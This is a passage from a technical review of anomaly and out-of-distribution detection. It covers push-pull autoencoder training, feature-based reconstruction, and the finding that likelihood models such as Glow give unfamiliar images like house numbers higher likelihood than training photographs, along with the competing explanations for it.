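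Yoon and colleagues report that a normalised autoencoder detects outliers much better than an ordinary one. The *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder* of 2025 applies a version of the idea in particle physics. In a normalised autoencoder, reconstruction error and likelihood rank inputs identically, so any general weakness of likelihood as a novelty score also applies to its reconstruction error.

### Training on artificial anomalies

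Engineers can also damage normal examples and train the network not to reproduce the damage. A denoising autoencoder receives a damaged input and learns to output the clean original. The push-pull loss of Yamaç and colleagues adds an explicit penalty for outputs that stay close to the damaged version.

Take a normal example $s$, add a perturbation $e$ to get $\tilde{s}=s+e$, and let $\hat{s}$ be the network's reconstruction of $\tilde{s}$. Write $d$ for distance and $\delta=d(\tilde{s},s)$ for the size of the damage. The loss is

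$$L_{PP}=d(\hat{s},s)+\max\bigl(0,\ \alpha\delta-d(\hat{s},\tilde{s})\bigr).$$

The first term pulls the reconstruction towards the clean original. The second pushes it away from the damaged input until the two are at least $\alpha\delta$ apart, so the required gap grows with the damage. The constant $\alpha$ scales this gap, and setting $\alpha=0$ leaves only the denoising autoencoder. The full training objective adds the ordinary reconstruction error on undamaged examples, to keep reconstructions accurate, and an optional penalty to encourage sparse codes.

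Suppose $s$ is (1, 1), $\tilde{s}$ is (3, 3) and $\alpha$ is 1, so $\delta$ is about 2.83. A network that restores (1, 1) has zero loss, while one that copies its input and returns (3, 3) has a loss of about 2.83 from each term, or 5.66 in total.

The team proves that if the push term is small for a perturbed input, the reconstruction error on that input must be large. But the guarantee covers only the kinds of perturbation sampled in training. The autoencoder can still reconstruct other kinds of anomaly well, so the method assumes that real anomalies depart from normal data in roughly the directions the engineers simulated.

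The complete method has a second stage. The team freezes the trained autoencoder and trains another one inside its latent space, again with push-pull, to remove blind spots that the first stage left. With the digits 4, 5 and 7 as normal, the AUROC rose as follows:

| Version | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Two-number code, after Bouman and Heskes | 0.866 |
| Nine-number code | 0.893 |
| The same, trained as a denoising autoencoder | 0.895 |
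| Nine-number code with push-pull | 0.897 |
| Push-pull and a second stage | 0.909 |
| The same with a sparsity penalty | 0.928 |
| The same with parts of the images masked in training | 0.929 |

The larger code accounts for 0.027 of the total gain of 0.063. Push-pull in the first stage accounts for only 0.004, which is within the variation between runs, but it matters more when combined with the other changes. A second stage without push-pull left the score at 0.893, and the sparsity penalty without it slightly lowered the score. The same combination of changes does not suit every set of digits. With 1, 3 and 7 as the anomalies, the second stage raised the push-pull score from 0.722 to 0.816, but adding the sparsity penalty lowered it to 0.782.

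### Tests on photographs and standard benchmarks

For their tests on photographs, Yamaç and colleagues gave the full method the same clean training images as the plain autoencoder, and damaged them with synthetic blur, sensor noise, resampling and JPEG compression. They then tested whether the detector could identify degraded photographs in 16 settings. The tests included rain and underwater haze, which were absent from training, and motion blur from real video.

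| Degradation | Settings | Plain autoencoder | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added noise | 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Blur | 7 | 0.568 | 0.903 |
| Rain | 5 | 0.440 | 0.958 |
| Underwater | 3 | 0.295 | 0.985 |
| Average of all settings | 16 | 0.504 | 0.941 |

This is the best evidence that push-pull training can carry over to damage nobody simulated, though the rain and underwater figures need some caution because their clean photographs came from a separate high-resolution collection. The detector may partly have responded to differences in content or sharpness. For one set of blurred photographs, the plain autoencoder's score fell from 0.411 to 0.162 when the clean photographs came from the separate collection instead of being sharp versions of the same scenes.

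The full method did worse than the plain autoencoder on the mildest video blur, scoring 0.600 against 0.727. It also reconstructed clean video frames less accurately, averaging about 20 decibels below the plain autoencoder, which corresponds to a mean squared error about 100 times as large. Its reconstructions were still far more accurate than the variational autoencoder's.

On CIFAR-10, with one class of photograph as normal and the other nine as anomalies, the full method averaged 0.717 over the ten choices of normal class. The plain autoencoder averaged 0.690 and the best earlier method in the comparison 0.696, so the gain is modest, and the benchmark is an old one made of tiny pictures. On CIFAR-100 the full method reached 0.689, well below the 0.788 of another method that learns to restore attributes erased from the image.

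For these standard benchmarks, the team chose which training checkpoint to report using a validation set that contained anomalies. An engineer without example anomalies couldn't choose one this way, so the published scores are probably somewhat better than a real deployment would achieve.

### Reconstructing features instead of pixels

Even with the second stage, the digit 9 remained hard to detect. The team tried raising an alarm if either the image error or the second stage's change to the code was large. This raised detection of the 1s to about 60%, but 87% of the 9s still went undetected. The team blames the use of pixel distance.

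Zhou's autoencoder instead reconstructs features, which are the activations in a trained classifier's second-to-last layer. These features keep most of what distinguishes the classes and drop much of the irrelevant detail. The method needs a classifier, and it assumes that anomalies look unusual in the features the classifier has learned.

The obvious version failed badly. Zhou used CIFAR-100 as the normal data and crops from two other photograph collections, TinyImageNet and LSUN, as anomalies:

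| What the detector scores | TinyImageNet crops | LSUN crops |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 0.892 | 0.700 |
| Features, plain distance | 0.367 | 0.075 |
| Features, distance divided by feature length | 0.986 | 0.981 |

Classifiers tend to respond weakly to unfamiliar images, so the anomalies had short feature vectors, which tend to have small reconstruction errors. Dividing the error by the length of the original vector removed this effect. Zhou's complete method also separately reconstructs what each layer of the encoder loses, which allows a much smaller code. *Diffusion-based Layer-wise Semantic Reconstruction for Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) extends layer-by-layer reconstruction to diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step.

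Zhou's method works best when the classifier makes very confident predictions, so Zhou trained the classifiers without weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. On CIFAR-100 this lowered one classifier's accuracy from 78% to 77% and another's from 77% to 72%. The second drop is a serious drawback for a tripwire, because it makes the protected system worse on ordinary inputs.

*READ* (Jiang, Ge and colleagues, 2023) kept a pixel autoencoder but measured its error by passing both the image and its reconstruction through a classifier and comparing the resulting features. It added to this error the distance from the image's features to the nearest known class. Because simple images reconstruct too well, it also halved the reconstruction error of images that compress about as well as typical training images, so that unusually simple or complex images stand out more.

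With CIFAR-10 as the normal data, the class distance alone averaged an AUROC of 0.902 and the reconstruction error alone averaged 0.754. Together they reached 0.908, and the complexity adjustment raised this to 0.923. The reconstruction error helped more when the threshold was fixed to accept 95% of normal images, where adding it cut the share of anomalies accepted from 46.3% to 37.6%. Yamaç and colleagues did not include Zhou's method or READ in their 2026 comparison, so it is unclear how either would compare with push-pull training.

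READ performs below its average on anomalies that resemble the normal data. CIFAR-100 contains the same style of tiny photographs as CIFAR-10 but different kinds of objects. On CIFAR-100 images, the complete READ detector scored 0.792, while a baseline that uses only the classifier's highest class probability scored 0.878. An older detector that uses class distance without reconstruction scored 0.797, so the autoencoder did not improve detection on these images.

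## When unfamiliar images receive higher likelihood than training images

Nalisnick and colleagues found that models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave a higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers than to those photographs. This contradicts Premise 1 as applied to likelihood, which is that a density model trained on normal data gives unfamiliar inputs a lower likelihood. Because total probability is fixed, a model that gives its training data a higher likelihood must give something else a lower one, but the inputs with lower likelihood may not be the ones an engineer would call unfamiliar.

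### Three ways to compute a likelihood

An autoregressive model goes through an image one value at a time and predicts each value from those before it. The log-likelihood of the image is the sum of the log-probabilities of the individual values:

$$\log p(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log p(x_j\mid x_1,\dots,x_{j-1})$$

PixelCNN is a well-known image model of this kind, and language models do the same with text. A variational autoencoder's exact likelihood averages over every code that might have produced the image, which is too much to compute, so researchers use an estimate or a lower bound.

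A normalising flow is an invertible function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a list $z=f(x)$ of the same length. Training pushes the lists for the training images towards a simple distribution $p_z$, usually a standard normal. The change-of-variables formula then gives the likelihood exactly:

$$\log p(x)=\log p_z(f(x))+\log\left|\det\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|$$

The first term is the latent density. The second, the volume term, measures how much $f$ stretches the space around $x$. For example, if $x$ is a single number and $f(x)=10x$, then $f$ maps an interval of width 0.1 to one of width 1. Both intervals hold the same probability, so the density is ten times as high in the original interval, and the volume term adds $\log 10$.

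Researchers usually report image likelihoods in bits per dimension, $-\log_2 p(x)/n$, where a lower figure means a higher likelihood. A model that treated all 256 brightness levels as equally probable at every position would score 8.

### House numbers under a model of animals and vehicles

Nalisnick and colleagues worked mainly with Glow, a flow from 2018 that was good enough to generate convincing images. They trained it on four datasets and measured the average bits per dimension on test images that the model had not seen:

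| Training data | Test images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | SVHN house numbers | 2.389 |
| SVHN house numbers | SVHN house numbers | 2.057 |
| FashionMNIST clothing | FashionMNIST | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST clothing | MNIST digits | 1.833 |
| MNIST digits | MNIST digits | 1.262 |

The CIFAR-10 model assigned house numbers a log-likelihood 1.075 bits per dimension higher than its own test photographs. Each image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image. The model's density at a typical house number is therefore roughly $2^{3300}$ times its density at a typical photograph. The whole distribution of scores for house numbers had shifted, so a few odd images did not cause the gap.

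Training data had a comparatively small effect. The model trained on house numbers scored them 0.33 bits better than the CIFAR-10 model did, whereas house numbers and photographs differed by 1.4 bits when each had its own model.

A tripwire built on this score would do worse than chance on this pair of datasets. Schirrmeister, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, measured an AUROC of 0.088 for Glow, which means that a random house number scored as more novel than a random photograph in only about 9% of comparisons.

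The same thing happened with other pairs of datasets. A Glow model trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, assigned higher likelihood to SVHN than to the portraits. Another, trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet, assigned higher likelihood to SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than to ImageNet, by a wide margin for SVHN and a modest one for the other two. PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder also assigned higher likelihood to the unfamiliar images in both pairs in the table.

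The reversal occurs in only one direction. A Glow model trained on SVHN gives CIFAR-10 photographs a lower likelihood than SVHN images, as premise 1 requires, and Schirrmeister and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.983. As with reconstruction error, reversing the score would therefore make the detector fail in the cases where it now works.

Nalisnick and colleagues found that stopping training early would not have helped, because house numbers received higher likelihoods than photographs at every stage. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glow models barely changed the result. Images of one constant colour received the highest likelihoods of all, at 0.589 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model, so images from a camera with its lens covered would score as some of the most normal possible.

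### The volume term and a control experiment

A flow's likelihood has two parts, a latent density and a volume term, so the team checked which one made the likelihood higher for SVHN's house numbers. The latent density was slightly lower for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, as one would hope, but the volume term was clearly higher, which more than made up the difference. The volume term therefore seemed a likely cause, especially as the training objective directly rewards making it large.

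To test the suspicion, they built a version of Glow whose volume term was the same for every image and so could not affect the ranking. Glow consists largely of coupling layers, each of which copies half of its values unchanged and uses them to compute a scale and a shift for each value in the other half. The logarithms of the scales add up to the layer's contribution to the volume term, so they removed the scaling and kept the shifts. House numbers still received a higher likelihood than photographs.

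Later measurements still suggest that the volume term is important. Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, ranked CIFAR-10 images by their likelihood under an ordinary Glow model and compared the result with the rankings from each term alone. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.9975 for the volume term and 0.588 for the latent density. *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity* (2024) reports that, in experiments on images of controlled complexity, both terms rose as the images became simpler.

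These findings are compatible. The volume term accounts for most of the ranking in an ordinary Glow, but when that term is held constant, the latent density alone produces a reversal. The cause must therefore be able to act through either term.

### Why lower variance can raise likelihood

Nalisnick and colleagues proposed that the spread of the data causes this effect. Suppose a model has learned a standard normal distribution for a single number. Its log-density at $x$ is $-x^2/2$, leaving out a constant. Data that match the model have a variance of 1 and an average log-density of −0.5. Data with the same mean but a variance of 0.25 average −0.125, which is higher, even though the model fits the training data perfectly. Over 3,072 independent values, the difference would be 1,152 natural-log units, or about 1,660 bits.

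For a general model, they approximated $\log p$ by a quadratic around a point $x_0$ and assumed that the two datasets share that point as their mean. Write $p^*$ for the training distribution, $q$ for the unfamiliar one and $\Sigma$ for their covariance matrices. The linear terms cancel, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)]-\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p(x)]\approx\frac{1}{2}\mathrm{Tr}\left\{\nabla^2_{x_0}\log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q-\Sigma_{p^*})\right\}.$$

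Near a peak the second derivatives are negative, so data with less variance come out with a higher likelihood. For the constant-volume Glow with a normal latent distribution of variance $\sigma^2$, the expression reduces to

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\left(12.3\,\alpha_1^2+6.5\,\alpha_2^2+14.5\,\alpha_3^2\right).$$

The three numbers are the amounts by which CIFAR-10's variance exceeds SVHN's in each colour channel, summed over the 1,024 pixel positions. The team describes this by saying that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. The $\alpha$s depend on the network's weights, but their squares cannot be negative. The formula therefore predicts the reversal for practically any weights, which would explain why neither longer training nor an ensemble removed it. Swapping the two datasets changes the sign of the result, which would explain the asymmetry.

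The team tested the idea directly by moving pixel values towards middle grey, which reduces their variance. As expected, the likelihood of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN images went up. The idea also correctly predicted which datasets would receive higher likelihoods than ImageNet from a model trained on ImageNet.

However, the approximation is crude, and a more recent experiment counts against its simple form. Lu and colleagues added faint random noise to SVHN images. The average pixel variance hardly moved, from 0.05023 to 0.05027, and remained well below CIFAR-10's 0.06262. Yet the noisy house numbers fell below the photographs in likelihood. (The paper gives the variance of the noise as 0.0064, but the reported change fits a standard deviation of 0.0064, which is less than two of the 256 brightness levels.)

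Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, found the same sensitivity in Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA. The AUROC against noisy SVHN images rose quickly towards 1 once the noise's standard deviation exceeded about 0.01. In a camera's tripwire, sensor noise too faint for a person to notice could therefore determine whether an unfamiliar scene raises an alarm.

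Lu and colleagues conclude that variance cannot explain the reversal. This holds for the variance of individual pixels, but the general formula uses whole covariance matrices, which also include how pixels vary together. For example, if two neighbouring pixels each have a variance of 0.05 and their correlation is 0.999, the difference between them has a variance of only 0.0001. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.0064 raises each pixel's variance by less than 0.1% but raises the variance of the difference by about 80%. A model that has learned how closely neighbouring pixels match will give the noisy pair a much lower likelihood.

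### What image likelihood mostly measures

An image's likelihood depends mostly on how similar its neighbouring pixels are. Schirrmeister and colleagues took each pixel's difference from the average of the 3 × 3 block around it and measured the distribution of these differences. In every collection of natural images they examined, the differences clustered around zero, with the sharpest peak in SVHN. They then scored whole images by adding up the log-probabilities of the differences. This score uses no neural network and no information about objects, but its Spearman correlation with the likelihood from a CIFAR-10 Glow was above 0.83. For a small Glow applied only to patches of 8 × 8 pixels, the correlation was more than 0.95.

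They also made hybrid images by combining the amplitudes of one picture's Fourier transform with the phases of another's. The amplitudes record how much coarse and fine detail an image has, and the phases record where that detail goes. A hybrid looks much more like the picture that supplied the phases, but its likelihood correlated above 0.8 with that of the picture that supplied the amplitudes and below 0.05 with that of the picture that supplied the phases.

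Models trained on different images rank images similarly by likelihood, as expected if likelihood measures smoothness more than content. For every pair of Glows trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN or the broad 80 Million Tiny Images collection, the correlation was above 0.96. A detector's scores should depend on its reference distribution, but these likelihoods barely did. Only the contribution from Glow's last stage, which encodes more of an image's overall shape, differed much between models, with an average correlation of 0.26. The earlier stages' contributions vary over a much larger range, so they dominate the total likelihood.

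Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, explain how a flow comes to work this way. In many coupling layers, the copied and changed values alternate in a checkerboard pattern. Large scales increase the volume term, but they also push the latent values far from zero, which lowers the latent density. The layer can avoid this drop in density if the shift first cancels most of the original value. This requires the layer to predict that value accurately, and a pixel is easiest to predict from its neighbours.

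A flow's ability to predict missing pixels carries over to almost any image. A flow trained only on clothing accurately predicted the missing pixels of handwritten digits, and its scales were largest in areas of one colour. Simple images have large areas of one colour, so they get high likelihoods.

Kirichenko and colleagues then prevented the flow from predicting pixels from their neighbours by having each layer change the top or bottom half of the image using only the other half. The flow instead learned to encode information about the top half in the bottom half, which the next layer used to rebuild the top. To restrict both routes, the team forced the networks that compute scales and shifts through a narrow bottleneck. A flow trained on clothing then gave clothing a much higher likelihood than digits. On CelebA, the bottleneck narrowed the gap, but SVHN still received a slightly higher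 likelihood. The mechanism therefore explains much of the reversal, but restricting it did not fully remove the problem.

Schirrmeister and colleagues saw a similar effect when they replaced Glow's convolutions, which favour local patterns, with fully connected layers. With clothing as the normal data and digits as the anomalies, the AUROC rose from 0.15 to 0.81, but the new model modelled clothing much worse, at 4.8 bits per dimension compared with 2.9. Fully connected layers may also explain a dissenting result. *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) reports that masked autoregressive and block neural autoregressive flows, which normally use such layers, suffered less from the reversal than Glow, PixelCNN++ and RealNVP, an earlier flow.

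A model can assign unfamiliar images higher likelihood than training images even though its probabilities must sum to 1. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that for any bounded density and any finite set of unfamiliar images, another density gives every training image exactly the same likelihood and the unfamiliar images arbitrarily high likelihood. The proof keeps the density unchanged in tiny regions around the training images, small enough to contain at most half of the total probability, and moves the rest into tiny regions around the unfamiliar images. Both densities score equally well on the training objective, so the kind of solution training finds must depend on the network's design.

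### Tables of data and extracted features

The reversal is much rarer when the inputs are not pixels. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted flows to the 1,792 features that a classifier trained on ImageNet produced for each image. With CelebA or SVHN as the normal data, AUROC was close to 1. With CIFAR-10 as the normal data and SVHN as the anomalies, it was 0.73, which is above 0.5 but far from reliable.

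Tabular data is an even clearer exception. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, tested a simple flow on all 47 tabular datasets in the ADBench collection. Its AUROC fell below 0.5 only on a yeast dataset, where it was 0.465. Eight of the 13 other detectors also scored below 0.5 there, so the dataset is probably just hard. The flow's average AUROC of 0.858 was the highest of the 14 methods. The team chose each method's settings by its average AUROC across the datasets, which requires labelled anomalies, so an engineer without any might do somewhat worse.

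Their explanation starts from an exact expression for the gap in average log-likelihood between normal data $P$ and unfamiliar data $Q$ under a model $P_\theta$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{P}[\log P_\theta]-\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\log P_\theta]=D(Q\,\|\,P_\theta)-D(P\,\|\,P_\theta)+H(Q)-H(P)$$

Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly the model fits each dataset, and $H$ is entropy, roughly how varied the data are. A detector works only if the gap is positive. Even for a perfect model of the normal data, the gap is negative if $H(P)$ exceeds $H(Q)$ by more than $D(Q\,\|\,P)$.

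When each value contributes a slight bias in the wrong direction, the total bias grows in proportion to the number of values, while random variation between inputs grows more slowly. A bias too small to matter against the random variation in a table with 20 columns can therefore determine the ranking of images with 3,072 values. Most ADBench tables have fewer than 100 columns.

Kim and colleagues tested this by reducing images to fewer components. With CIFAR-100 as normal and SVHN as the anomalies, AUROC rose from 0.084 with 1,024 components to 0.349 with 30. The rise supports the argument, but AUROC stayed below 0.5, so dimension cannot fully explain the reversal. They also point to correlation between features. They estimate that the number of independent directions in which the image datasets vary is at most 2% of the number of values in each image, compared with 39% to 81% of the number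 of columns for four of the tables. A table with hundreds of strongly correlated columns, such as readings from a bank of similar sensors, may therefore behave more like an image than like a typical table.

### Flow matching, diffusion and other newer models

Better image generators have not removed the problem. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, trained continuous flows by flow matching, a current method for training image generators, and used their log-likelihoods as novelty scores:

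| Normal data | Anomalies | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 |

After seven years of progress in modelling, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 and SVHN has risen from about 0.09 to about 0.11, and the asymmetry remains. The team also tested the CIFAR-10 model on damaged photographs, where its AUROC was 1.00 for added Gaussian noise but only 0.20 for Gaussian blur and 0.19 for altered contrast. Reconstruction error from Stable Diffusion's autoencoder showed the same pattern.

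Lu and colleagues found that an autoregressive transformer, a diffusion model and several other networks tended to rank smooth, uncluttered CIFAR-10 images as the most likely. One exception was DINOv2, a network that learns image features without labels, though it followed the pattern on larger images. In their most extreme test, they trained models on a single photograph, the one that the fully trained models had ranked as least likely. Glow trained this way still ranked test images much as the full model did, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.89 at two points in training. The transformer's correlations were 0.94 and 0.96. For PixelCNN++ the correlation was only 0.13, apparently because it had learned the colours and textures of that one photograph. For Glow and the transformer, the reference distribution had almost no influence on which images counted as normal.

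*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) gives a small example in which a less accurate density model is the better detector. Normal data follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and anomalies follow one with mean 2 and the same variance. A perfect model of the normal data assigns −2 and 2 the same likelihood, and its AUROC is about 0.86. A badly wrong model with its mean far to the left assigns lower likelihood to larger numbers, and its AUROC is about 0.92, the highest any score can achieve. The same paper compares flows of several sizes trained on CelebA and finds that those with better likelihoods were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 images.

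The best score for telling two distributions apart is the ratio $p(x\mid\text{OOD})/p(x)$, and a density model supplies only the denominator. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) shows that likelihood is the optimal detector when anomalies are uniformly distributed, because the numerator is then constant. Images drawn uniformly from all possible pixel values look like television static. House numbers, blurred photographs and the view through a covered lens are much smoother, so they don't fit this assumption.

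## Rival explanations of the likelihood failure and the scores they led to

Researchers have offered several explanations of why unfamiliar images can receive higher likelihoods than training images, and most of these led to a corrected score. They disagree mainly about whether a perfect model of the training data would also assign higher likelihoods to unfamiliar images. If it would, better generative models will not make likelihood a reliable novelty score.

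### High density in a small volume

In the earlier example of a standard normal model, the detector fails even though the model is perfect. Each input has 3,072 values, and test inputs with a standard deviation of 0.5 instead of 1 have log-likelihoods about 1,150 nats (natural-log units) higher on average than normal inputs. The log-likelihoods of normal inputs have a standard deviation of only about 39 nats, so practically every test input has a higher likelihood than every normal one, and the AUROC is 0.

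The model will still almost never generate such an input. Density is probability per unit of volume, and far more volume lies far from the origin than close to it. Nearly all samples therefore lie in a thin shell at a distance of about $\sqrt{3072}\approx 55$, while the test inputs lie at about 28. This shell is the model's typical set. A distribution's typical set contains the inputs whose negative log-likelihood is close to its average, the distribution's entropy.

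In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) conjecture that image models behave like this too. They argue that ordinary images fall in the model's typical set, while house numbers fall in a region that has high density but is too small to produce samples. They point out that a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 never generates images that look like house numbers.

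Their test raises an alarm when likelihood is unusually high as well as when it is unusually low. For a batch of $M$ inputs, it computes

$$\hat\epsilon=\left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}-\log p(x_m)-\hat H\right|,$$

where $\hat H$ is the average negative log-likelihood of the training data. To set the threshold, the team drew many batches from held-out normal data and took the value that 99% of them stayed below. The test flagged these shares of unfamiliar batches:

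| Model and normal data | Unfamiliar data | $M=2$ | $M=10$ | $M=25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST letters | 1% | 1% | 1% |

False alarms stayed at 5% or below. But most tripwires have to evaluate inputs one at a time, and averaging over a batch only helps if the unfamiliar inputs arrive together.

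*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* reports results for a single-image version, which scores each image by how far its log-likelihood lies from the average. For a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, this raised the AUROC on SVHN from 0.083 to 0.845. On CelebA portraits, it lowered the AUROC from 0.621 to 0.458, because the portraits' likelihoods are close to those of the training photographs.

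The PixelCNN row shows the same weakness. The likelihoods of clothing and letters overlap almost perfectly, so no batch size would help. With Glow trained on CelebA, the unfamiliar photographs had an average likelihood closer to the training average than the held-out portraits did.

Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, construct an anomaly that the test must miss even when the model is perfect. In the standard normal example, the squared values of the input 1.4, 0.2, 1.4, 0.2 and so on average exactly 1, so the input lies in the middle of the shell even though its alternating pattern is obviously not random noise.

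They therefore look for leftover patterns instead. A model predicts each value from the ones before it, and the test measures whether the prediction errors are still correlated with one another. For normal images they should not be. The team tried this with a linear model, which amounts to fitting a single multivariate normal distribution to the pixels:

| Normal data | Anomalies | Low likelihood | Unusual likelihood | Correlated errors |
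|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.11 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| TinyImageNet | SVHN | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.99 |

Wang and colleagues take the second column from the right as a sign that deep networks do not cause the reversal, since even a single normal distribution shows it and a two-sided test corrects much of it. But a single normal distribution is a very poor model of photographs, so estimation error could explain its failure equally well. The last column also suggests that these benchmarks mostly test for differences in texture, because a linear model does not represent objects.

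Another result counts against the simplest version of the typicality account. If house numbers had high likelihood because they fell inside the shell in a flow's latent space, then each image's distance from that shell should be enough to flag them. Nalisnick and colleagues tested this distance measure with Glow trained on CIFAR-10, and it flagged only 35% of SVHN batches, even with 25 images per batch. With clothing as the normal data, it flagged no batches of digits. Their own test, which uses the whole likelihood including the volume term, flagged every batch of that size in both cases.

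### Density depends on the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, question whether density measures unusualness at all. They start from the principle that, given unlimited data and a perfect model, re-encoding inputs without losing information should not change which ones a detector flags as anomalous. For example, an image should be equally anomalous whether its file stores brightness values or their square roots. But re-encoding changes densities, so it can change which inputs a density-based detector flags.

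Suppose normal inputs are numbers between 0 and 1 with density $2x$, so that small numbers are rare. Rewriting each input as $y=g(x)$, for an increasing function $g$, divides its density by the slope $g'(x)$:

$$p_Y(y)=\frac{2x}{g'(x)}$$

With $y=x^2$ the slope is $2x$ and the density is 1 everywhere. With $y=x^3$ it is $2/(3x)$, which falls as $x$ rises.

| Input | Density of $x$ | Density of $x^2$ | Density of $x^3$ |
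|---|---|---|---|
| $x=0.1$ | 0.2 | 1 | 6.67 |
| $x=0.9$ | 1.8 | 1 | 0.74 |

Three detectors can each have a perfect model of the same data and still differ in what they flag, if one uses the original values, one their cubes and one their squares. Suppose each is set to flag the 1% of normal inputs with the lowest density. The detector using the original values will flag everything below 0.1. The one using cubes will flag inputs whose original value is above about 0.995. The one using squares can't rank the inputs, because they all have the same density.

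Le Lan and Dinh prove that this holds in any number of dimensions. For almost any ranking of inputs, an invertible change of format that alters only one coordinate can produce densities with that ranking. They also show that, in two or more dimensions, a change of format can swap the densities of any two points while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Typicality has the same problem, because its test for a single input uses only the density.

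Nobody chooses an image format to sabotage a detector, so one might dismiss the theorem as a curiosity. But cameras routinely apply brightness curves that resemble $g$, and datasets like CIFAR-10 consist of photographs that somebody has shrunk. Le Lan and Dinh also give an example in ordinary pixel colours. Almost all pixels are shades of near-black, spread evenly over a range of colours, and about one in a thousand is white. The white pixels occupy a range a thousand times smaller, so white and near-black have the same density. A person would pick out the white pixels as anomalies, but a density score can't. (The paper prints the share of white pixels as $1001^{-3}$, but its densities only come out equal with $1/1001$.)

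They favour a ratio of two densities, $p(x)/b(x)$, where $b$ describes a background distribution. Changing the data's format divides both densities by the same slope, so the ratio stays the same. Plain likelihood treats $b$ as uniform, the assumption discussed earlier, but by the coordinate argument, which distribution is uniform depends on the data's format.

### Estimation error and the limits of any score

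Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, reject both accounts and attribute the failure to the trained models. They assume that house numbers lie outside the support of the CIFAR-10 distribution, so that sampling from it would never produce one. A perfect model would then give house numbers a density of zero. A change of format cannot make a zero density nonzero, so the coordinate argument would not apply to house numbers.

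They make three arguments against typicality:

- If the supports did overlap, no detector could separate the two datasets perfectly.
- A wrong model could then detect house numbers better than the right one, which they find implausible as a basis for the task.
- The choice of the typical set is arbitrary.

For the last argument, they consider a long sequence of independent ones and zeros in which each value is 1 with probability 0.75. The typical set contains the sequences with about 75% ones. It excludes the sequence of all ones, even though that is the most probable sequence. With 100 values, the sequence of all ones is $3^{25}$, or roughly 850 billion, times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 ones. Replacing one of those sequences in the set with the sequence of all ones gives a set of the same size and slightly higher probability. A small set that contains nearly all the probability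 can therefore include or exclude the sequence of all ones.

This is correct, but most engineers would still be suspicious of a hundred ones in a row, because they know that a stuck sensor produces that sequence much more often than chance does. Their suspicion rests on a belief about how things go wrong, which neither probability nor typicality provides.

Zhang and colleagues use a small calculation to show how a model that generates convincing photographs can still misjudge house numbers. It assumes a million equally probable normal inputs and 10,000 impossible ones. A model that wrongly moves 1% of the probability to the impossible inputs gives each of them a probability of $10^{-6}$ and leaves each normal input with $0.99\times10^{-6}$, so every impossible input outranks every normal one. Yet 99% of the model's samples are normal, and its average loss on normal data rises by only about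 0.01 nats, from 13.8155. With 100 impossible inputs, moving 0.01% of the probability is enough, and the loss rises by about 0.0001 nats.

In the original Glow measurements, encoding house numbers took 0.33 bits per dimension more with the CIFAR-10 model than with a model trained on house numbers, or about 1,000 bits more per image. Roughly, this is the gap we would expect if the CIFAR-10 model gave all house numbers together a probability of about $2^{-1000}$. Nobody would ever see a house number among its samples, and removing that probability would improve the training loss by an amount too small to measure. So if this is an error, ordinary training would do almost nothing to correct it.

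The team also showed that an existing network can represent a better solution. They trained PixelCNN++ to raise the likelihood of clothing and lower that of MNIST digits. The AUROC rose from 0.097 to 1.000, while the average log-likelihood of held-out clothing fell only from −1,550 to −1,562. This training method is not a usable repair because it needs examples of the anomalies.

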